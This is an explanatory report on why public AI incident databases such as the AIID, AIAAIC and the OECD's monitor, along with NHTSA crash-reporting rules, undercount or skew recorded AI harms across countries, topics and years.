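# How differences in reporting culture distort the record of AI incidents

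## How an AI failure becomes an entry in a record

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm. For example, a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, or the police arrest an innocent person because a face-recognition program matched the wrong photograph. Since the late 2010s, a handful of organisations have kept public lists of these events, compiled mostly from news stories. Governments, companies and researchers now treat these lists as evidence of how much harm AI does, and where.

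The largest list belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, and held about 18,700 entries in the autumn of 2026. The OECD notes on the list's front page that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither observation settles whether AI has become more harmful. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count combines how readily people notice and report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often a given amount of use ends in harm. The count can therefore rise even while AI is getting safer, if people use it more or report incidents more readily.

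### Incidents, hazards and the willingness to report

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event that involves any of four kinds of harm: injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly have led, or could still lead, to an incident.

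A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Under the OECD's wording, it would presumably be classed as a hazard. The AI Incident Database, a separate list, counts it as an incident only if something outside the system stopped the harm (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). For example, an event qualifies if a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down.

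A third list, the AIAAIC Repository, defines an incident more narrowly in one respect. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) quotes its definition, which covers an event "that becomes public". An event that stays private is therefore not an incident, and asking how many incidents are missing requires a broader definition that includes events nobody has heard of.

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, which analysts measure in users, conversations or miles driven. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. The reporting probability is the share of real incidents of a given kind that end up in a given record, and under-reporting means this share is below one. Under-reporting distorts comparisons when it differs between groups or changes over time.

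The reporting probability depends largely on reporting culture, meaning the habits, incentives and rules that determine whether people in a country, industry or firm report what went wrong. The term comes from the study of industrial accidents. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1997) used it for a climate in which the people who work with a hazard "are prepared to report their errors and near-misses", and treated it as one component of a wider safety culture. Reason thought that people normally stay silent because reporting takes extra work, they doubt that management will act on it, they would often rather forget the episode, and above all they fear punishment for themselves or their colleagues.

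Reason looked at two aviation schemes that had overcome this. Both gave reporters confidentiality and, as far as was practicable, protection from discipline. In both, the office that collected the reports had no power to punish, reporting was easy, and reporters quickly got useful feedback. Reports to NASA's scheme for American aviation rose from about 400 a month at the start to more than 2,000 a month by the mid-1990s. At British Airways, safety reports from flight crews more than trebled between 1990 and 1995, while the number in the severe and high-risk categories fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. Anyone who saw only the total would have concluded that the airline was becoming much more dangerous. The severity figures come from the same reports, so they are not an independent check, but a crew would find it harder to keep quiet about a serious event than about a trivial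 one.

British Airways also ran a program that scanned its aircraft's flight recorders for anything outside safe limits. This is active surveillance, which detects events without depending on anyone's willingness to report them. The public AI lists have no equivalent and can include only what someone has already made public.

### Who keeps the lists

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, a small American non-profit. Anyone may submit a source, usually a news article but sometimes a court filing or a social media post, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident, adds to an old one or belongs elsewhere. According to the AIID's *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant collected the first large batch by searching Google for keywords drawn from links that two researchers had gathered, then reading the promising results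 on the first three pages. The same page advises readers to treat the contents as "public incidents" only, since no law required anyone to report the rest.

By mid-2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions for these incidents, from 123 named contributors and an unknown number of anonymous ones. But the leaderboard on the database's *About* page credits the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 3,336 reports, more than half of the total.

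Charlie Pownall founded the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository in 2019. According to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page, it began as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became an open, public-interest resource, independent of government and industry. People curate this list by hand as well. Members of the public can submit cases through a web form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*. AIAAIC reviews each submission and is especially interested in cases where there was demonstrable harm or where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash.

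Software compiles the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) from news articles. A news service called Event Registry goes through more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards the AI-related groups that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles in each group, and the group gets the most common classification. The system receives about 1,000 AI-related groups a day. The OECD puts the number of resulting entries at around 10 a day in one place and an average of 30 in another, and the growth of the list during 2026 fits the higher figure better. The software attaches new articles to an event for four days, so a story that appears later is likely to enter as a separate event.

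These methods produce lists of very different lengths. For a study of how organisations respond to incidents, *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew 1,200 entries from the AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from AIM. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined all three databases. After screening AIM's entries for actual harm and merging duplicates, they had 9,001 incidents, 6,129 of them from AIM. AIM's own list by then had more than twice that many entries.

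### Six stages between the harm and the entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel with six stages. Someone has to detect the harm, and someone has to attribute it to an AI system. A record of the harm has to be created and survive, and that record has to reach someone willing to report the harm. The database then has to capture the report, and the report has to fit the database's scope.

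One event that got through all six involved the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed an emergency motion containing AI-generated legal errors in the bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. Such errors are easy to detect because judges and opposing lawyers read motions closely and can check every citation. They are also fairly easy to attribute, because invented case law has become a familiar sign of language model use. The court's file preserves the motion, and the public can read it. Capture is fairly easy too, since Atherton and McGregor put court filings in the top class of sources for a new entry. The event is in scope because they count an AI-generated legal error as an incident once it enters a consequential legal workflow, and filing a motion meets that test. If a colleague had caught the errors in the draft, the failure would normally have left no entry.

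Mengesha and colleagues imagine the opposite case, in which a credit-scoring model penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. Each applicant sees only one refusal, and an unfair refusal looks much like a fair one. The harm lies in the pattern of refusals, which nobody can see without the lender's full records. No applicant has the money to pursue the matter, and no journalist takes it up. The lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has named the pattern. The event is lost at the first or second stage.

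Real cases run into problems at every stage of this process. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) single out recommendation algorithms, which may affect thousands of people without visibly harming any one of them. They also discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal was recorded, but the database's editors could not establish when the algorithm was first used in the decisions, and they had to choose between one entry for the whole scandal and one for each family.

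The decision to disclose an incident often lies with the provider, which makes the system available, or the deployer, which uses it in its work. Either may hold the only record of the event and have the most to lose from publishing it. Mengesha and colleagues mention that governments also suppress information about incidents connected with terrorism for reasons of national security.

Whether an incident is recorded depends on money and staff as well as press coverage. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) describes eight years of hand curation on a tight budget, with hosting costs that had begun to rise. The AIID's inclusion criteria exclude many more events. Its editors look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, resulting harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. A laboratory demonstration of a security hole does not meet these criteria, nor does a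 chatbot outage that thousands of users complain about, unless the outage itself did serious damage. AIM has a separate category for hazards and AIAAIC includes controversies, so an event that one list excludes can still appear in another.

Losses compound across stages, so a modest loss at each one can leave most events out of the record. If each of six stages keeps 70% of the events that reach it, the record holds about 12% of the original events (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12).

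Real events differ in their chances of passing each stage, and this affects the make-up of the record more than its size. If half the events are conspicuous, with a 95% chance at each stage, and half are obscure, with a 45% chance, the average chance is still 70%. Now 37% of all events get in, three times as many as before, but only about one entry in 90 comes from the obscure half, so a reader of the record would hardly know that such events occur.

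### What a count is made of

The three quantities combine in an identity:

recorded count = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability

Exposure times harm rate gives the number of harms that happened, and the reporting probability is the fraction of those harms that pass through all six stages. The identity holds by definition as long as each harm produces one entry, which is often not the case. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for chatbot conversations in 2025 that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 12 matching entries, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of these harms came from two entries that summarised a wider pattern. The opposite happens when AIM splits one event into several entries.

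Differences in the probability of reporting can distort a comparison between countries. In a hypothetical example, countries A and B each have 10 million users of an AI system.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 10 million |
| Harms per 100,000 users | 2 | 6 |
| Harms that happened | 200 | 600 |
| Reporting probability | 20% | 3% |
| Entries in the record | 40 | 18 |

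The record shows more than twice as many incidents in A as in B, although a user in B is three times as likely to be harmed. Dividing by the number of users, which is an exact measure of exposure in this example, leaves the ranking reversed because the two countries have equally many users. A still has 4 entries per million users and B has 1.8. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against presenting incident counts as comparative safety rates unless they have both a defensible measure of exposure and a clear account of coverage bias.

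The gap between 20% and 3% can arise even if B's people are only somewhat less likely than A's to notice a failure, blame the software, keep a note and speak up. If the losses fall evenly over the six stages, A lets through about 76% of events at each stage and B about 56%. A could quickly improve its standing by discouraging reports, without preventing any failures.

### When a trend can be trusted

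Comparing a country with its own past is safer. By the identity, this year's count divided by last year's equals the growth in exposure, times the growth in the harm rate, times the growth in the reporting probability. If the reporting probability has not changed, the last factor is one, and the ratio is the same whether the record includes 20% of incidents or 2%.

Suppose country A doubles its users to 20 million the following year, while its harm rate falls from 2 to 1.5 per 100,000. There are now 300 harms, up from 200, and if 20% are still reported, the record gains 60 entries, compared with 40 the year before. Entries and harms have both grown by half. An analyst who knows that use doubled can divide the growth in entries, a factor of 1.5, by 2 and correctly conclude that the harm rate fell by a quarter, without knowing what share of harms is reported. Mengesha and colleagues rely on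 this property when they prefer trends to absolute numbers, provided that the method of measurement stays fixed.

If newspapers' interest in AI raises the reporting probability to 40%, the same 300 harms produce 120 entries. The count has tripled, and by the same division the harm rate appears to rise by half in a year when it fell by a quarter.

There are good reasons to think that the reporting probability for AI changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for AI insurance, describes two opposite pressures on the AIID. More public attention brings in more reports, which makes incidents seem to grow along with use. But as AI becomes routine, each failure is less newsworthy and fewer are reported. These two effects may not cancel out. Recording methods also change. In November 2024, the OECD replaced the older machine-learning methods in AIM with language models,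 and it has been re-annotating earlier entries since then to make them consistent. A shift in the kinds of AI in use can also change the overall reporting probability. If chatbots replace scoring models, a larger share of failures becomes visible, even if each kind of failure is as likely to be recorded as before.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) points out that databases typically file incidents by the date of the report, which can be days or months after the event. If analysts re-sort the entries by the date of the event, the latest months appear to have fewer incidents because their reports have yet to arrive.

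Recorded incidents can increase while the rate of harm falls, as estimates for chatbot conversations about self-harm suggest. Between 2024 and 2025, matching entries for the United States rose from 2 to 12 in the AIID and from 8 to 77 in AIM. Mengesha and colleagues used user statistics and figures that OpenAI had published about ChatGPT to estimate the number of conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that these rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and that those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. By these estimates, harm grew by a factor of 1.7, far less than the entries did, and the share of conversations that went wrong fell from 60% to a third. The estimate is rough because it applies one company's figures to every chatbot. AIM's 77 entries also came down to three individual cases after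 the researchers removed duplicates and general trend stories. Allowing for the uncertainty in their numbers, the researchers put the probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen at 59%.

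## What audits of the public AI incident databases have found

Discussions of AI harm often cite two sets of figures. One is the number of incidents the AIID recorded, which rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. The security consultancy RockCyber cites these numbers from the 2026 AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University. The other is AIM's monthly average, which rose from 92 in 2022 to 324 in 2025. Several groups of researchers have examined the entries behind counts like these to find out where they come from, who submitted them and which kinds of harm they describe.

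### Rising counts and falling shares

The AIID's count for a given year can keep changing long after the year is over. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes the 109 incident numbers that the database added between February and April 2026. During those months, Atherton searched news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans for events that the database had missed. Some of the new entries cover events that are two or three years old, including advertisements from 2023 and 2024 with apparently fake videos of well-known Croatians, and similar advertisements for medical products in Bulgaria. Because of this search, an analyst who sorts entries by the date of the event will now find more incidents in 2024 than before, and one who sorts them by the date of entry will find more in 2026.

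RockCyber attributes the 2022 dip in the AIID's incident count to limits on collection. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AIID rose 50% year-over-year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed the 2024 total by October. If collection was unusually limited in 2022, some of the early growth reflects only a recovery in collection.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) is growing much faster. It held about 18,935 entries on 10 November 2026 and, by the OECD's count, about 19,660 on 5 December. That is 29 more a day, or roughly 870 a month, more than twice the average people quote for 2025. The comparison is loose because the total includes hazards as well as incidents and the OECD is still re-annotating older entries.

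The OECD also publishes a chart of incidents and hazards as a percentage of all AI events in the news. This share is now around 3%, with about 29 entries a day out of roughly 1,000 AI-related groups of articles. At AAAI 2026, an AI conference, the OECD team described a rising number of incidents but a stable share. By the end of the year, the OECD described the share as falling on the monitor's front page.

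The number of reported incidents can rise while their share of AI news falls. Suppose newspapers cover 10,000 AI events in one year, of which 400 are incidents, and 20,000 the next year, of which 600 are incidents. The count has risen by half, while the share has fallen from 4% to 3%. If editors had simply become twice as interested in all AI news, the count would have risen to 800 with no other change, so a total of 600 would be a good sign. But if the extra stories are mostly about product launches and stock prices, the share falls even though harm and the reporting of harm have both increased. Dividing by all AI news removes the effect of general media interest only if that interest raises coverage of incidents and of everything else in the same proportion. It also does little to account for exposure, since people can use a product a great deal without newspapers writing about it.

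The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and finds that some are gaining share of coverage, some are losing it, and others rise and fall. A theme can lose share even as its number of entries grows. If privacy entries rise from 50 to 60 while the total doubles, privacy's share falls by 40%.

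### Countries and languages

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) examined AIAAIC and the AIID as they stood in May 2024. The United States accounted for 424 of AIAAIC's 905 entries, or 46.9%. The United Kingdom had 59, China 53, India 21 and Canada 18. Per person, the United States had about 85 times as many entries as India.

Part of this gap may come from how AIAAIC assigns countries. The label can refer to where an incident originated or to the place it mainly affected, so an American product that harms people in Brazil could count as American. The AIID had no country field at the time, but the companies that appeared most often as deployers were all American, led by Tesla, Facebook and Google. American companies run many of the most widely used AI systems, so even a complete record would mention them often.

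The eight news sites that supplied the most reports to the AI Incident Database (AIID) were all American or British, with the Guardian first at 143. The AIID began as an English-only collection. According to Mengesha and colleagues, some contributors now use Google Translate and language models to cover news in other languages. But in *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed all 962 incidents that the database held in March 2025 and still described its reports as almost exclusively English.

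Atherton's search of the Balkan press gives some idea of what an English-language record leaves out. Scams that used fake videos or voices were the largest category of new entries, with 22 cases. At least nine of these came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, which together have about 15 million people. The entries could appear without any increase in AI use or harm in those countries. The search also affected the mix of harms because it included fact-checking sites, and fact-checkers spend much of their time on fake videos.

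Newspapers that share a language still choose different stories, so translation would not remove every difference between countries. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) compared English-language coverage of AI in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They searched GDELT, a global index of online news, for 40 keywords. They removed press releases and lost many articles to paywalls and dead links, which left 31,252. They then used a language model to identify the 12,385 articles that described negative effects of AI and to sort these effects into seven categories of risk. The table gives the percentage of each country's articles that mentioned each of the three most common categories. An article can count towards more than one.

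| Country | Social, economic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

The differences between countries were statistically significant in every category except privacy and security. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the legacy of apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East may explain why South African and Israeli outlets wrote more about discrimination and toxic content. It is impossible to tell from the figures whether a country's coverage reflects its preoccupations or its actual problems, and many of the articles concern risks that have not yet led to harm. The researchers also took 31 of their 40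 search keywords from the New York Times and the other nine from articles in the AIID, which may have skewed the sample toward stories that describe AI in the same terms as the American press.

Within the United States, coverage also varied with the outlet's politics. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 36.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 24.9% from left-wing outlets, but the two groups often covered different events. Right-wing outlets wrote about Google's Gemini depicting the American founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that rejected applicants of colour, and about the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when a face-recognition tool flagged her as a carjacking suspect. A contributor who reads only one kind of outlet will miss many of the cases the other covers.

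Counts may be low for China, India, Africa and Latin America because people there use AI less, because contributors do not read the local news, or because local journalists cannot publish what they know. The second reason probably explains much of India's low count. Allaham and colleagues found plenty of articles about AI risks in India's large English-language press, yet AIAAIC had only 21 Indian entries in 2024. One editor added nine scams from four small countries within three months, so a similar search in Hindi, Bengali or Tamil would probably find many more.

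Press restrictions are a different problem, because translation cannot recover stories that no outlet could print. The AIID's new entries for early 2026 include two from China that ordinary people could observe. In one, Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan and stranded some passengers. In the other, a Tencent chatbot insulted a user who had asked for help with code. A failure inside a police or welfare system would have fewer witnesses and be easier to keep out of the news. Such failures may therefore be missing from the record, but this is only a guess, and two entries cannot confirm it. To test it, researchers would need a thorough search of Chinese-language sources and separate figures on how widely people and authorities in China use each kind of system.

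AIM collects reports more widely, so its most recent entries are more varied. Of the 18 latest entries on the OECD's list in early December 2026, six were from the United States, three from Asia, one from Egypt and most of the rest from Europe. None came from India, sub-Saharan Africa or Latin America. These entries cover only two days, which is too little to establish a pattern, but they suggest that automatic collection reduces the American share without filling all of the gaps.

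### Who sends the entries in

A small number of people have shaped the AIID. Agarwal and Nene found that by May 2024, four named individuals had submitted about half of its 657 incidents. Atherton alone had submitted 23%, and anonymous contributors another 15%. In a later count by Mengesha and colleagues, the 123 named contributors accounted for 4,932 submissions, or 84% of the total. Most contributors have sent in a single report, so a count of contributors overstates how widely the work is spread. Richards and colleagues note that the most prolific submitters are or were editors of the database.

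Mengesha and colleagues learned from correspondence between the AIID and its contributors that most contributors send in articles about incidents they happen to read about. The database's contents therefore depend on what these people read and care about. Even a few people could avoid this distortion by searching systematically. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents about ShotSpotter, a system that police use to locate gunfire from sound recordings. They warn that police technology may be prominent in the database because of sampling, since a small team of editors submitted many of the reports.

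The number of articles attached to an incident, which ranges from one to 58, is also a weaker sign of how much interest the incident aroused than the database's designers had hoped. One person often gathers most of the articles. One such submitter told Richards and colleagues about stopping the search when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when time ran out. The researchers therefore gave this number little weight in their analysis.

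The databases are also not independent of each other. AIAAIC is one of the AIID's top submitters, with 25 incidents by May 2024, and Mengesha and colleagues expect the AIID and AIM to draw on many of the same news stories. Two databases may therefore list the same incident without having found it independently.

### Duplicates, warnings and trend stories

AIM does not depend on volunteers, but its software makes mistakes that a human editor would usually avoid, such as listing warnings as events. Of the nine entries in the OECD's list dated 2 December 2026, three are incidents and six are hazards, and five of the six hazards are warnings from a person or an agency. Elon Musk warned in interviews and podcasts that AI could lead to human extinction, and the Greek prime minister warned students in Athens about fake videos before elections. A hazard is supposed to be something that could plausibly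 lead to harm, and it is hard to see how a speech about deepfakes could. Hazards made up 5,312 of AIM's 14,530 entries in the spring of 2026, or 37%, so quoting the combined total as the number of incidents overstates it by more than half.

Users of AIM can filter out the hazards, but the remaining incidents may still be repeats. One of the three incidents from 2 December concerns Anthropic's use of pirated books to train its models and the $1.5 billion settlement that followed in 2025. The new entry mentions a Croatian novelist whose work was among the books, and that local angle was apparently enough for AIM to record the old story as another incident.

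AIM's four-day window makes this kind of repetition likely because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, articles about an incident often appear months or years after it happened. A death may make the news when it occurs, again when the family sues and once more when the company settles. Other entries are composites, which describe a general trend rather than a single event.

Mengesha and colleagues checked AIM's 77 entries on chatbots and self-harm for 2025 and found only three individual cases, because so many entries were repeats or composites. The eight entries for 2024 came down to one case. The AIID did better, with six of its 12 matching entries for 2025 describing individual people. Of the other six, three described safety tests in which researchers had provoked a bad response, and three were composites.

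Researchers disagree about whether to use a source like AIM. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* left it out because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader than those of the other two lists. In contrast, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. The researchers excluded duplicates and coded every incident by hand. Without AIM they would have had at most 188 cases, but with it, their results mainly reflect the news that one automated service collects.

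### Slow and private harms

The definition of an incident excludes some kinds of harm. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* examined 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC, both of which treat an incident as a single event. Harms that build up over months or years, such as a decline in critical thinking or damage to the environment, seldom involve one event that an editor could record. The paper suggests that sensational and familiar topics such as deepfake impersonation may be over-reported, while problems that companies find during development may be under-reported because firms have little reason to publish them. People who secretly use AI at work or university also try to keep that use from being reported.

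These gaps affect the study's main finding. Malicious use was the most common cause of harm, with 198 cases, compared with 56 in which a model had presented false information as fact. These counts do not establish that misuse is the bigger problem. If reports of malicious use are only 23% more likely to get through each of the six stages between a harm and an entry, they are about 3.5 times as likely to reach the list (1.23⁶ ≈ 3.5), which would account for the whole difference. This is plausible because a victim of a deepfake usually knows that something is wrong, whereas a person who receives a false answer may never find out.

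The study also contrasts its results with earlier work by Velázquez and colleagues on 639 incidents involving all types of AI. Most harms in that sample were unintentional and fell on the person using the system, whereas most in the newer sample fell on people who had not used it. The study attributes the difference to generative AI, which makes it easy to produce fake images of other people. That is probably part of the reason, but newspapers' interest in deepfake stories would also raise the recorded share of harms to non-users.

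Jiao and colleagues state that their ranking of harms to children describes public reporting. The largest category, harms to a child's dignity and identity, has 475 incidents, 316 of which involved sexualisation. Psychological harm is second with 409, including 79 cases of addiction or compulsive use. The researchers warn against concluding that sexualised images outweigh emotional dependence or subtle persuasion, which develop in private and rarely produce anything a journalist could report. Their list of possible harms included desensitisation, but none of the 1,331 incidents fell under it.

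Two of their cases show the difference. In Almendralejo, Spain, pupils used an app to turn ordinary photographs of their classmates into fake nude images. The images spread through group chats, and the victims, their parents and the police could all see what had happened. In the other case, a fourteen-year-old formed an attachment to a character on the chatbot service Character.AI over several months and then died by suicide. The attachment developed in private, and the public learned of it only because of the death. Children who become dependent on a chatbot and later recover, or who keep using it, would not appear in any of the three databases.

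General news coverage of AI has the same bias. In the six-country comparison, the category that includes over-reliance on AI and loss of human control over decisions received the least attention, appearing in 9.3% of articles. Richards and colleagues explain that news tends to favour surprising or controversial events and is likely to leave out harms that nobody has yet described clearly or investigated.

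Classifying the entries also adds some uncertainty. Jiao and colleagues had two team members independently code a sample of 150 incidents and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the cause of the failure, and the researchers treat their findings about causes as provisional. In 112 incidents, the available reports lacked the detail to identify any harm to an individual. When Mengesha and colleagues asked several people to decide which entries matched a precise question about injuries from self-driving cars, average agreement on a similar scale was only 0.56. Car crash injuries are among the most concrete AI harms, so agreement on vaguer harms could well be worse.

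### Missing events and lower bounds

An audit needs a baseline to establish that a group is over-represented among the entries, and the size of the skew depends on the baseline chosen. Americans are heavily over-represented in AIAAIC relative to population. They would be less over-represented relative to use of AI, but nobody can know how much less without figures on use in each country.

Nobody can tell from a database's entries how many events are missing. A list of 1,000 incidents, half of them American, would look the same whether the true number of harms was 2,000 or 2 million. Even a perfectly balanced list could contain only a tiny fraction of what happened. Unlike the other audits, Atherton's Balkan search extended beyond the database, but it could find only events that some outlet had already published.

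Defenders of the databases reply that a partial record still provides a minimum estimate. The OECD acknowledges that its entries are probably only a subset of all incidents and hazards, but calls them a useful starting point. Mengesha and colleagues go further, arguing that under-reporting is so widespread that even a database that counts some incidents several times probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm.

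The argument that database counts are a lower bound is good for hand-checked entries but weaker for raw totals. A count is a lower bound only if every entry describes a separate event that really happened, and many entries rest on allegations that no court has tested. If a harm is rare and newsworthy, duplicates could push the count above the true number. For common and private harms the bound will hold, but it may be too low to be much use. The self-harm cases suggest this, since the databases contain a handful of individuals, while the estimated number of harmful conversations runs into millions.

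A lower bound also cannot support a ranking. If there were at least 198 cases of malicious use and at least 56 of false information, there may still have been far more cases of false information than of malicious use. The same problem affects comparisons between countries or years, and most claims people want to make with these databases are comparisons of this kind.

The other defence is that the entries are valuable as individual cases. Critics of the AIID complain that news stories rarely contain enough technical detail for engineers to learn from, and companies seldom add their own accounts. One exception is the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Richards and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis of it by Macrae that identified 24 separate sources of risk. But Macrae could draw on public reports by the authorities that investigate transport accidents, and most incidents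 in the database have no comparable reports.

Richards and colleagues think that the news stories are better evidence of how people respond to a failure. In 2023, pupils at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of their classmates. The database's articles on this incident describe how parents organised meetings, the school promised to raise awareness, and the police had difficulty investigating because nobody could produce the images. A researcher can compare this incident with similar ones that drew no response and look for reasons for the difference, without knowing how many such incidents occurred.

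## Why some industries leave a fuller record: cars, medical devices and courts

Public lists of AI incidents depend on published stories. In a few industries, a regulator or court also keeps an official file, and failures enter it whether or not a journalist reports them. Car crashes, medical device faults and false legal citations reach these files by different routes, and each route makes some kinds of failure more likely to be recorded than others.

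### Which crashes American companies must report

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated features. The current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least within a limited area, as in a robotaxi. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. In customers' own cars, Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) are Level 2 systems.

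The order currently names 106 manufacturers, developers and operators. Each must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and someone was killed or taken to hospital, an air bag went off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was hit. For automated driving systems, a crash also qualifies if a vehicle needed a tow. These reports are due within five days. Less serious crashes of automated vehicles go into monthly reports, unless the damage is probably no more than $1,000 and another road user ran into the automated vehicle. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, up to a total of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

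Under these rules, a company must report a crash if the system was on, whoever was at fault. Nobody has to attribute the crash to the software, a step at which many other AI failures drop out of the record. The company also cannot wait for proof, because the five days begin when it learns of an alleged crash from any source, including a news story, a complaint or a lawsuit. Under the older rules, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, manufacturers had to report a death only if somebody had already alleged a defect. They reported quarterly, and nothing in the reports identified vehicles with automated features. The drawback of the new rules is that the file includes many crashes that no software caused, such as those in which an inattentive driver hits a stationary robotaxi.

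NHTSA's amended order took effect on 16 June 2025. A tow-away alone no longer makes a driver-assistance crash reportable, and the $1,000 threshold excludes some minor crashes of automated vehicles. NHTSA also relaxed the one-day deadline for reporting the most serious crashes, having found that it often did not follow up for several days anyway. Two companies involved in the same crash no longer both have to report it unless they have different information. These changes make sense for an agency that wants fewer useless reports, but anyone who plots the reports over time has to allow for a break in mid-2025. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA rejected requests to change the 30-second window, partly because a change would make it harder to compare trends with earlier versions of the order.

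Sierra Espeland (2026), an NHTSA analyst, counted 1,493 separate crashes of vehicles with an automated driving system engaged between July 2021 and June 2025. NHTSA now expects about 5,425 such reportable crashes every year, more than three times the total for those four years. Most of the increase presumably comes from the growth of robotaxi fleets. The agency also expects about 3,704 reports a year on driver assistance. It first described that figure as a high-end estimate, then found it consistent with the reports it was receiving.

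### Why Tesla files most of the driver-assistance reports

Tesla accounts for about 85% of all driver-assistance reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes, according to Lambert's (2026) investigation for the electric-car site Electrek, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. Tesla's customers probably drive more miles with these systems on than any other company's customers, so a large share would be unsurprising even if the cars were equally safe and every company reported equally well.

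But some manufacturers learn of crashes more reliably than others. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a guide to the data, explains that some cars transmit a record of a crash to the manufacturer almost immediately. Other manufacturers hear about a crash only if the owner complains, and even then the owner may not mention that the system was on. A company does not have to report what it does not know, and the order does not require it to investigate further. A manufacturer can therefore report few crashes because its cars are safe or because they transmit little data.

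This effect can be larger than it seems. Suppose Tesla learns of 90% of its reportable crashes and the other manufacturers learn of 15% of theirs. In every 100 reports, Tesla's 85 would represent about 94 crashes, and the other companies' 15 would represent 100. Tesla would account for slightly under half of the crashes, despite filing 85% of the reports. These percentages are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones.

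Transmitted data also has gaps. In a letter to NHTSA, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two US senators pointed out that Tesla's automated system receives nothing if a crash destroys the car's communication equipment, and that this has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. Tesla must still report such a crash if it learns of it another way. But the equipment is most likely to fail in the most violent crashes, so a record based only on transmitted data would tend to miss the most harmful ones.

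Mengesha and colleagues put vehicle crash filings in the top tier of evidence, meaning that an analyst can read the amount of harm directly from them. That seems fair for robotaxis, since the operators monitor their own fleets and the vehicles record a lot of data. It is too generous for driver assistance, where the chance that a crash is reported varies so much between manufacturers that NHTSA warns against treating the data as representative of all crashes.

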